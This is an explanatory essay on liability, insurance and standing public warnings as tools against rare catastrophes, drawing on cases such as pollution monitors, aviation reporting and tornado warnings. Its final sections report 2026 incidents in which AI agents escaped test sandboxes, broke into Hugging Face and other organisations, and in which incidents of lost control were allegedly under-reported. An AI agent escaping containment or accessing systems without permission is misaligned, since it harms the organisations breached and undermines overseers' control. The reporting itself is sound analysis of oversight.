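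The European Union has moved away from special liability rules for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A cyberattack that closed banks for a week might cause enormous losses but little harm of the kinds the directive covers.

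Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop, meaning that taxpayers would cover losses above some level. The nuclear scheme began with one, and the terrorism insurance market still has one. Trout thinks the effect of a backstop depends on its design. If the government charged developers a realistic price for it, they would pay every year for the harm they might do, even harm that no private insurer would cover. If the government charged nothing, it would create severe moral hazard. A realistic price is hard to find in practice, and the nuclear estimates differed by a factor of fifty.

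### Does the retreat of insurers make developers careful?

On one view, the insurers' retreat is good for safety, because a developer that cannot pass its losses to anyone else has to bear them and so should be more careful. The opposing view is that liability deters no developer, insured or not, because the losses from these catastrophes would far exceed any developer's assets.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much the company could pay in damages. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It stood to receive about $79.4 billion more from selling shares in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together these come to about $211 billion, not counting what it has earned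 and spent since June.

This is five times what the hypothetical developer in the earlier example needed before its safety programme paid for itself. For a harm of $100 billion, Anthropic is not judgment-proof, and the first view is roughly right.

If the possible harm is instead $1 trillion, halving a 1% risk is worth up to $5 billion a year to society, but a company that can lose only $211 billion would pay at most about $1.1 billion for it. Liability still deters accidents whose losses exceed a firm's assets, but only up to a point. The developer has no more reason to avoid a trillion-dollar accident than one costing $211 billion, and nothing to gain by making the larger one less severe.

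The real figure could be lower or higher. Anthropic has also committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. After a catastrophe, its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left. On the other hand, its shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Victims could never collect most of that sum, because it depends on future sales that a catastrophe might end. But shareholders would lose it even without a lawsuit, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on liability law.

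These sums also undermine part of Trout's scheme. He saw little point in a liability cap much above $200 billion, but a cap at that level would now be slightly below the money that at least one developer has readily available. For that developer, it would work more like the nuclear cap does for a large utility than for a small one, because it would excuse the company from paying damages it could afford. Compulsory insurance might well divide the industry as the Texas bond did, and matter mainly to smaller developers with few assets to lose.

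Most of the new exclusions apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, not directly to developers. These businesses may respond by demanding that developers promise to cover their losses. Bloomberg Law recommends asking for such promises. If large customers succeed, the exclusions will shift the cost of failures back towards the companies best able to prevent them. Small customers have less bargaining power and will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

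When insurers retreat, a developer loses two useful checks, even if the risk to its own money gives it the right incentive. It no longer pays an annual premium for a catastrophe that has not happened, and no outside engineer inspects how it works. Small specialist policies could matter more than their limits suggest, because insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover it. The test happens even though the developer may be buying the policy mainly to reassure regulators and investors. However, the insurer decides whether to test for anything related to a catastrophe, and one with $50 million at stake has little reason to examine harm beyond that amount.

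David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, has suggested a way to expose managers to personal financial risk. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls that lets staff report problems internally. Sacks noted that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny cover under a directors' and officers' policy, which protects executives from paying claims themselves. The example of the New England bankers suggests that this kind of personal exposure can work. But the risk of losing cover also gives executives a strong reason to stop staff from putting warnings in writing.

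## The case for keeping a threat in public view

Financial exposure can lead executives to keep warnings private. Supporters of standing warnings want them published and updated often enough that people remember the threat without a disaster.

The argument for keeping a threat in public view starts with how people judge risk. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most chose the start because words beginning with K are easier to think of, but third place is more common. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic is consistent with how flood insurance take-up rises after a flood and then declines. A pollution reading on people's phones every morning might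 keep a danger in mind indefinitely.

Keeping a danger in mind does not reduce harm unless somebody acts, and there are three routes from a signal to safety:

- **Self-protection.** People avoid the danger, for instance by staying indoors on a smoggy day. The danger itself remains.
- **Public pressure.** People use the information to press firms or officials to reduce the danger.
- **Expert learning.** Specialists study small failures and fix the cause before it produces a large one. The wider public may hardly notice.

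### China's air monitors and self-protection

Before 2013, people in Chinese cities often mistook pollution for fog. On 27 November 2011, newspapers and the national weather service blamed fog for flight delays and cancellations. That day, a satellite measure of particles in the air over many northern cities was at least nine times the usual level for China. Local governments ran the official monitors and often manipulated the results. The official index also left out PM2.5, the fine particles that can enter the lungs and bloodstream.

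In 2013 the environment ministry began a national programme that put more than 1,400 monitoring stations in 337 cities, home to about 98% of the population. The stations sent their readings straight to the ministry, which published them in real time and let app developers use them. Bypassing local officials affected the figures, with reported levels of PM10, a coarser kind of particle, rising by 35% immediately after cities switched to automatic monitoring.

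In *From Fog to Smog*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019) used the programme's gradual introduction to measure its effects. Cities joined in three waves between January 2013 and December 2014, mostly in order of administrative rank, which the government had set years earlier. The researchers used satellite measurements of pollution because there were no reliable ground readings before the programme. They compared how people behaved in dirty and clean weeks, before and after their city began publishing readings.

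Before a city joined, the number of card purchases in shops did not vary measurably with pollution. Afterwards, a doubling of pollution cut weekly purchases by about 12 per 10,000 cards, only 1.4% of the average of 869. Most of the drop was in trips people could postpone, such as eating out. Sales of air purifiers roughly doubled within a year of a city joining.

Pollution also became less deadly once people could see the readings. The percentage increase in the death rate from a doubling of pollution fell by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Heart and lung deaths accounted for about 80% of the improvement, which was concentrated among people aged 60 and over. Deaths from injuries, which the readings should not affect, did not change.

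Barwick and colleagues estimate from these results that the programme saved about 114,000 older people a year, and that its health benefits were worth 93 billion yuan a year against costs of 9.5 billion. These totals are less certain than the changes in behaviour they are based on. The value placed on each life comes from American research, adjusted for Chinese incomes. A more direct comparison of death rates between cities found an average fall of 1.6%, but that estimate was imprecise. The clearest reduction, of nearly 4%, came in the most polluted fifth of weeks, when people had most to gain from staying indoors.

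The monitors had no separate effect on air pollution. China's air improved greatly in those years, but Barwick and colleagues credit strict emissions policies, which the monitoring may have helped officials enforce. Self-protection also depends on what people can afford. Deaths fell more in cities with more mobile phones and hospitals.

### Embassy monitors and pressure on governments

The US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly PM2.5 readings on Twitter for Americans in the city in 2008, five years before the Chinese programme. Hasan and Myllyvirta report in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that when pollution exceeded the top of the scale in November 2010, the account described the air as "Crazy Bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke and never expected to use. Chinese residents picked up the readings and demanded action. Feng (2025) reports in *State Department says it will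 stop publishing global air pollution data* that China eventually changed its air standards in response to public anger.

The embassy's readings probably helped to change policy, but they did little to help residents protect themselves. China blocks Twitter, and Barwick and colleagues found that before 2013 neither web searches for smog nor shopping trips in Beijing responded to the readings, so most residents evidently did not use them to plan their day. Activists did notice them, and the resulting arguments on Chinese social media were one of several pressures behind the national programme, along with new medical evidence and a growing middle class.

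The State Department later put monitors at dozens of other embassies and consulates, which allowed a wider test of the effect. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, compared cities with and without a monitor, before and after the monitors arrived. Their data cover 466 cities in 136 countries from 1998 to 2019, and 50 of those cities had an embassy monitor by 2020. PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre where the embassy published readings, which Feng puts at about 10% on average. Jha and La Nauze value the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million a year for the median city.

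Embassy payrolls provide a second check. The State Department pays diplomats extra for living in unpleasant places, and dirty air counts towards the extra pay. These payments fell after embassies installed monitors, even though a monitor could have raised them by showing how bad the air was. The median embassy saved about $34,000 a year, while a monitor cost less than $10,000 a year to own and run.

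The State Department did not choose the cities at random, so some may have been about to clean up their air anyway. The main satellite estimates are calibrated against ground monitors, so installing a monitor could change the estimate as well as the air. Jha and La Nauze also ran their analysis with a second dataset, which combines satellite readings with a model of the atmosphere.

Nobody knows exactly why the air improved. La Nauze suggested possible reasons to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, including implicit pressure from the US government, campaigning by residents and changes in individual behaviour. Residents may also have trusted the readings because the embassy had no reason to fake them.

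An experiment in China gives more direct evidence that public pressure can work. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025), from a University of Chicago research group, describes a trial by Buntaine and colleagues in which citizens complained to regulators about companies that broke pollution rules, some privately and others on social media. The public complaints cut the companies' violations by 60%, and local concentrations of sulphur dioxide fell by 12%. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that regulators acted because they wanted to avoid public unrest, which in this case outweighed their interest in economic growth. Such pressure works only if officials have reason to fear public anger and the power to reduce the pollution.

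### What happened when the readings stopped

In March 2025 the US State Department stopped publishing air-quality readings from its embassies, citing a lack of money. The monitors kept running, but the public could no longer see the results. Hasan and Myllyvirta count six countries that lost their only air-quality monitoring.

Researchers used the halt to study what happens when a standing warning disappears. NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) reports on a study of 46 affected cities by Zoey Yiyuan Zhou of Columbia University and colleagues. Pollution showed no significant trend in the 300 days before the halt, but three to four months after it, a satellite measure of pollution had risen by about 30%. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to a rise of only about 4% in PM2.5 at ground level, which is still harmful. The increase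 was greater in cities with fewer other monitors.

According to NPR, the study compared the same cities before and after the halt, so other changes in those months might explain part of the rise. The study also cannot show that companies polluted more because they felt unobserved, though Zhou thinks some may have taken the chance to save money. Pollution later fell somewhat, perhaps because residents or local governments started their own monitoring.

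La Nauze told NPR that the benefits of the embassy programme were still growing after ten years, whereas flood insurance take-up starts to fall soon after a flood. This supports standing warnings, since an hourly reading seems to hold people's attention, or at least officials' attention, longer than a single disaster does. But if Zhou's result is right, much of the benefit depends on the readings continuing, and a government can switch them off to save a little money.

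### Factories that must publish their pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory shows which factories release toxic chemicals, while an air monitor shows only that the air is dirty. Congress created the inventory after a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The next summer, a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required factories to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures. The reporting rule does not limit how much a factory may release, so any effect has to come from people reacting to the numbers.

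James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA released its first figures. Konar and Cohen found in *Information As Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This suggests that the bad publicity changed how managers behaved, although companies that surprised investors with high figures may also have had more pollution that was cheap to cut.

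Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s. The inventory may not account for all of the drop, since Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and there are no comparable figures from before the inventory began.

The larger doubt is whether the reports are accurate. Companies write their own, and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the readings did not show the large drops that companies had reported. Companies can also leave the inventory by keeping their use of a chemical just below the reporting threshold. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts during the 1990s. In both cases, reported releases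 fall more than actual releases. China dealt with a similar problem by taking control of the monitors away from local officials, who had been embarrassed by the readings.

The inventory was prompted by Bhopal, a sudden accident, but its figures consist mostly of routine releases. A plant could cut those every year while its safety valves rusted, so neighbours who watched only the annual total would learn very little about the chance of another such accident.

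### How pilots report their own mistakes

Specialists can learn about rare accidents from smaller failures that resemble them. The people who see these failures often caused them, so they have good reason to keep quiet. American aviation addressed this problem after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

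The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could punish pilots for the very mistakes it wanted to hear about. In 1976 it therefore had NASA, the space agency, start running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf. NASA has no power over anyone's licence. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
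2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, look for urgent hazards, and may phone the reporter to ask questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the reporter. It keeps no copy, and removes other details that could identify the people involved.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It can't order them to act.
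5. The anonymous report goes into a public database, and NASA retells some of the most useful ones in a monthly newsletter.

In return, the reporter gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. The person must have sent the report within ten days and can use the stamped strip to prove it. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

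Liability can discourage a company from recording its own risks, but aviation incident reporting can make a pilot who reports a mistake safer from punishment than one who stays silent. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) proposes similar reporting for AI and argues that such systems work only if they suit the interests of the people who have to report. It would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad or vague duties can discourage participation or bury useful reports under poor ones.

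Nobody knows how many accidents the aviation reporting system has prevented. It has received more than two million reports, and it is easy to find alerts that led someone to correct a confusing chart or a badly marked runway. But reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about a hazard may mean that the hazard is growing or only that more people are reporting it. People who fear a penalty also have more reason to report, which affects the kinds of events NASA hears about. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better engines, collision warnings and simulator training over the same decades. The whole country got the reporting system at once, so there are no similar airlines without it to compare. The case for the system rests on the individual fixes and its low cost, and is plausible but unproven.

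### Finland and Sweden after the Cold War

Some threats stay in public view even when no one publishes a measurement of them. Finland shares a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944. Sweden does not border Russia and has not fought a war since 1814. Both countries built shelters, stored supplies and trained conscripts during the Cold War, but their policies diverged after the Soviet Union collapsed.

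Finland kept most of its civil defence system. Builders must still put shelters in large new buildings, and the country has about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. The National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves of fuel, grain and medical supplies, funded by a levy on energy. Sweden sold or ran down most of its emergency stocks in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped requiring new shelters in 2002 and suspended conscription in 2010.

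Sweden differed from Finland more in its stockpiles than in its shelters. It still has about 64,000 shelters, with room for around seven million of its 10.5 million people, although many need repair. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Finland could draw on a state reserve of masks, some of them old, while Sweden had largely given up its own.

The obvious explanation, that Finns could not forget about Russia, may well be right, but comparing two countries can't establish it, especially when they differ in so many other ways. Finns had living memories of war and depended on sea routes that an enemy could close. Finland also had rules that kept the system going by default. A developer in Helsinki builds a shelter because the law requires it, whether or not anyone is worried about Russia that year, and the energy levy funds the supply agency so that it doesn't have to compete for money in every budget.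 Finland may have kept these rules because the threat stayed visible, but they might have lasted anyway.

Sweden's later history is a slightly better test, because comparing a country with itself holds its geography and distant past constant. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Sweden resumed civil defence planning in 2015 and brought back conscription soon after. A change in perceived threat therefore seems to change how much a country prepares. But Sweden was reacting to a sudden event abroad, much as flooded towns react to a flood, so its response is little evidence of whether a constant threat keeps people prepared. Neither country has had to use its shelters in a war since 1945, so comparing their preparations can't show how many lives those preparations would save.

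### What the working signals have in common

The cases with the best evidence share frequent updates, a measurable quantity, a known source and something the audience can do, though no case has all four in full.

| Signal | Updates | What it measures | Does it identify the source? | What its audience can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese air monitors | Hourly | Particles in the air | The city, not the polluter | Stay in, buy a purifier |
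| Embassy air monitors | Hourly | Particles in the air | The city, not the polluter | Press officials to act |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly | Pounds of each chemical | Yes, the factory | Sell shares, complain, cut releases |
| Aviation reports | Alerts as needed, monthly newsletter | Individual events, with no reliable rate | Often a procedure, place or device | Correct the fault |
| Finland's border with Russia | None | Nothing | Yes, a neighbouring state | Build shelters, store supplies |

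Being able to act on the information probably matters most. Beijing had accurate hourly readings for almost five years before most residents changed their behaviour, because the readings did not reach them in a form they could use. Frequency seems less important, since an annual figure was enough to worry shareholders. Knowing the source matters mainly for public pressure. People can close their windows without knowing whose smoke is outside, but they need someone to complain to, even if that is only the city government.

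The risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to measure. Smog harms people every week, so air-quality readings directly measure the harm. No instrument shows how close a chemical plant is to an explosion, so people have to rely on smaller events that may not share its causes. Pilots can often judge the connection, because nearly flying into a mountain begins with the same mistake as flying into one. With a new technology, people may not yet know which small failures have the same causes as a large one.

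## When do standing warnings stop working?

The embassy air readings lost their effect once the State Department stopped publishing them. People can also stop responding to a warning that is still visible. Some of these failures come from alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings that are frequent, false or never followed by harm. In other cases, people take a warning as good news, or governments copy a scheme that may never have reduced harm.

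### The terror alert that stuck at yellow

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government began publishing a colour-coded terrorism threat level. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five levels, from green to red, and started at yellow, the middle level. By the end of 2003 officials had raised the whole country to orange five times, each time for between ten days and a month. Later changes covered only particular industries, such as finance or commercial flights. The last change was in August 2006. When the government scrapped the system in April 2011, The Washington Times (2011) reported that aviation was still at orange and everyone else at yellow.

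People who heard that the threat level was yellow had nothing specific to do in response. The Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Homeland Security Advisory System* listed vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the system's problems. Even federal agencies, which had to plan for each colour, told auditors in 2004 that a move from yellow to orange hardly affected their work because they always kept security high.

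In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Homeland Security Secretary, gave a task force 60 days to review the colour-coded alert system. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reports that the task force found indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence". But Fran Townsend, who co-chaired it, said the alerts had worked reasonably well for the emergency services, according to the minutes of the meeting that approved the review (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). Constant contact with the department, which the public did not have, had made it fairly clear to those services what to expect.

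The task force also noticed that the level went up more easily than it came down. This is to be expected, since an official who lowers it a week before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it alone faces no obvious penalty. At the meeting Harold Schaitberger, who led the firefighters' union, said he thought New York, Washington and most other big cities had been at orange ever since 2001, which undermined the importance of the level. The chair replied that most of the country was still at yellow. Few commuters are likely to have known the colour if a member of the government's own advisory council was unsure of it.

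The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours but agreed on most of the other changes. They recommended that officials aim each alert at the region or industry under threat, explain the threat, tell people what to do, and lower the level again unless they could justify keeping it up. The system that replaced the colours in 2011 went further by giving every alert an expiry date. In *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System*, Taylor (2011) told readers at an army base in Alabama that there would no longer be a constant alert.

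In effect, the government gave up on a standing warning for terrorism and went back to warning people when it had something to tell them. An air monitor can run permanently because its readings change with the smoke, but the terror alert rested only on officials' judgement, which they had little reason to revise. The evidence that the alert failed is about confidence. Nobody showed that people came to harm because they ignored the alert colour, or that a more attentive public would have stopped any attack.

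### False alarms and tornado deaths

A tornado warning is a specific instruction to take shelter immediately. But about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

A high share of false alarms is hard to avoid when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A good detector sounds in 90% of the years when a disaster is coming and 5% of the years when it is not. Over a century, one would expect one disaster and about five false alarms, so roughly 85% of the alarms would be false. People who ignored the detector would usually be right, but they would also ignore its warning of a real disaster.

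People may start to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

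A forecaster who waits for better evidence before issuing a warning raises fewer false alarms, but also misses more tornadoes and gives people less time to respond. Simmons and Sutter found that the two effects on casualties were about the same size, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. Better forecasting can reduce both at once, and they credit the fall in false alarms over the period with cutting deaths by 4–11%.

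Deaths are an indirect measure of whether people ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, and therefore harder to escape. For more direct evidence, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the event what they had done after a warning. They estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher.

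The same survey asked people how often false alarms happened locally, on a scale from one to ten. One or two was the answer of 65% of them, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. The actual rate did not predict people's beliefs about it, and those beliefs did not predict what they did. So people seem to have responded to the actual rate even though they could not report it. Trainor and colleagues call for significant caution about their result and note that much of the older research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no such effect.

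A later, larger study also found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter.

So alarm fatigue is possible but not inevitable. Tornadoes are also a favourable case for keeping trust in warnings, because Americans in these states regularly see on the news what happens when a warning is true. People would have to keep trusting the hypothetical detector above even though it would give only one true alarm in a lifetime.

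### Near misses that reassure people

People can treat a lucky escape as a success, when it should make them more careful, or at least no less so. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and people who worked for NASA each judge a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or avoided failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

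In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier course more often than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily concluded that the statistical chance of failure was lower.

It can be reasonable to take some comfort from surviving a hazard, but surviving once justifies very little. Suppose a homeowner thinks a bad storm has either a 10% or a 2% chance of wrecking the house, and considers the two equally likely. If the house survives one such storm, the probability that the 10% figure is right falls from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98), or about 48%. Someone who stops buying shutters because of that drop has read far too much into one storm.

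Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's reaction to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern held for a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane and for an oil rig in the path of a storm.

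Researchers say a near miss can be seen as resilient, meaning that somebody's good work prevented the accident, or vulnerable, meaning that luck did. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, describes these more as ways of seeing an event than as kinds of event, and adds that most people find near misses reassuring by default. Safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see them as warnings.

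Describing near misses by how they could have ended may help keep warnings effective. Publishing the facts is not enough because, as PreventionWeb summarises the research, people with different near-miss experiences react differently to identical facts about costs and probabilities. But many of these findings come from people making choices about imagined storms and missions, and they give little idea of how long the effect of a change in framing lasts. A safety office that presents every small fault as a catastrophe narrowly avoided will also soon have a false-alarm problem. It is worth stressing how badly a near miss could have ended only where luck prevented a disaster, and establishing that takes an investigation.

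### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In January 1998 Los Angeles County health inspectors began giving restaurants grade cards, marked A, B or C, to display to customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had improved, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The results appeared to show that a simple public signal could reduce harm. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. A later research team found that officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

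*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) grew out of plans for a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that the researchers could not see how even a 20% effect would show up reliably. They went back to Los Angeles to find out why an effect had shown up there, and collected records covering decades instead of the original study's five years.

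Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Investigators traced it mainly to contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

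Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect" there. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they compared it with its southern neighbours using a model that let foodborne illness follow its own trend.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California. They accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That could explain some of what happened from 1998 onwards, but not why Orange County's rate had already dropped by a fifth between 1995 and 1997, before anyone in Los Angeles had seen a grade card. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones.

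They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, which may well be right. If so, restaurants got better at what inspectors scored, and diners noticed, but illness did not measurably fall. The scores themselves may be unreliable. Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge*, and concluded that scores in New York depended heavily on the inspector.

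A scheme like this can run for years without anyone noticing that it has no effect on harm, because everything people can easily see is improving. People discovered the error only because the harm was common enough to count, with about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year in Los Angeles in the late 1990s. There would be no such case counts to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

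### What AI has instead of an air monitor

Several public signals are meant to indicate the danger from frontier AI, and each could fail in at least one of these ways.

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the press. RAND found that misinformation dominated the incidents it examined, so a rising total would be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. If journalists lose interest in AI accidents, the total will fall, and it will look most reassuring when attention is lowest.

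Developers publish evaluations of their models, usually with a new release. Some of these test directly for dangerous abilities, which is closer to what people need to know. But each developer chooses many of its own tests and writes up the results, much as factories report on themselves for the Toxics Release Inventory. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not have that conflict of interest. It avoids recommending particular policies, which helps governments with different politics accept it, but readers are not told what to do about the risks, just as people are not when they hear that the alert level is yellow.

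Capability measures are the closest equivalent to a pollution reading, because they give a number that changes over time. One of the best known is the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For several years, it gave outsiders a single measure they could watch rise. In 2026 the tasks became too easy for the best models, and METR cautioned that it could not measure reliably above about 16 hours. METR would now find it hard to distinguish a model that can handle a week's work from one that can handle a month's.

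When a gauge reaches its limit, its reading stops rising, and people may wrongly conclude that the danger has levelled off. They can avoid this mistake if they notice the limit, as they did when the embassy monitor in Beijing reported "Crazy Bad" air. METR clearly cautioned about the limit of its tasks, but that caution is much easier to overlook. The remedy is to build longer tasks before the old ones run out, which takes money and staff in years when nothing has gone wrong.

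### The agent incidents of 2026

The events of summer 2026 were closer to a real warning. AI agents from leading developers repeatedly accessed outside computer systems without permission, mostly while the developers were testing the agents' cybersecurity abilities.

The best documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days in July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion, and disclosed its role on 21 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

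More cases followed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What became public or happened |
|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, disclose the July intrusion |
| End of July | Anthropic reveals that its models breached three organisations |
| Early August | Reports of further unauthorised actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full account and calls the July incident a "warning shot" |
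| By 10 September | Anthropic reveals a fourth case |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox during a training run and contacts an outside chatbot |
| 25–30 October | A security researcher's AI tool copies customer data from the software company WorkOS |

The July and August entries draw on Mousicos's *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported the fourth Anthropic case. The WorkOS case differs from the others because no developer was running the agent. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said he had deleted the data, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

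These were real breaches, but the known harm was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI said the attack had not disrupted the service. Compared with the power grid attack Stuart Russell imagined, these breaches count as near misses. Were they resilient or vulnerable near misses?

Both readings soon appeared in print. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at a security company stressed that the agents had been in controlled evaluations and that the companies had found their weaknesses before criminals could use them. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" fits the vulnerable reading, as does the September essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions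 of dollars of damage.

The sequence of events mostly supports the vulnerable reading. OpenAI noticed the July activity six days after the last action that Hugging Face's investigators recovered. Those investigators believe the agents were looking for answers to their test, so the damage was limited largely by the goal the agents happened to have. WorkOS discovered its intrusion after five days, by which time the bulk copying had finished. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, its monitoring caught the escape within minutes. This was a clear improvement, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours.

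### The response by December

The companies acted first. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their internet access and increased monitoring. In August and September it announced pauses in some training. Later in September, several large AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act were already before Congress, so neither was a reaction to these events.

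The most forceful official response came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

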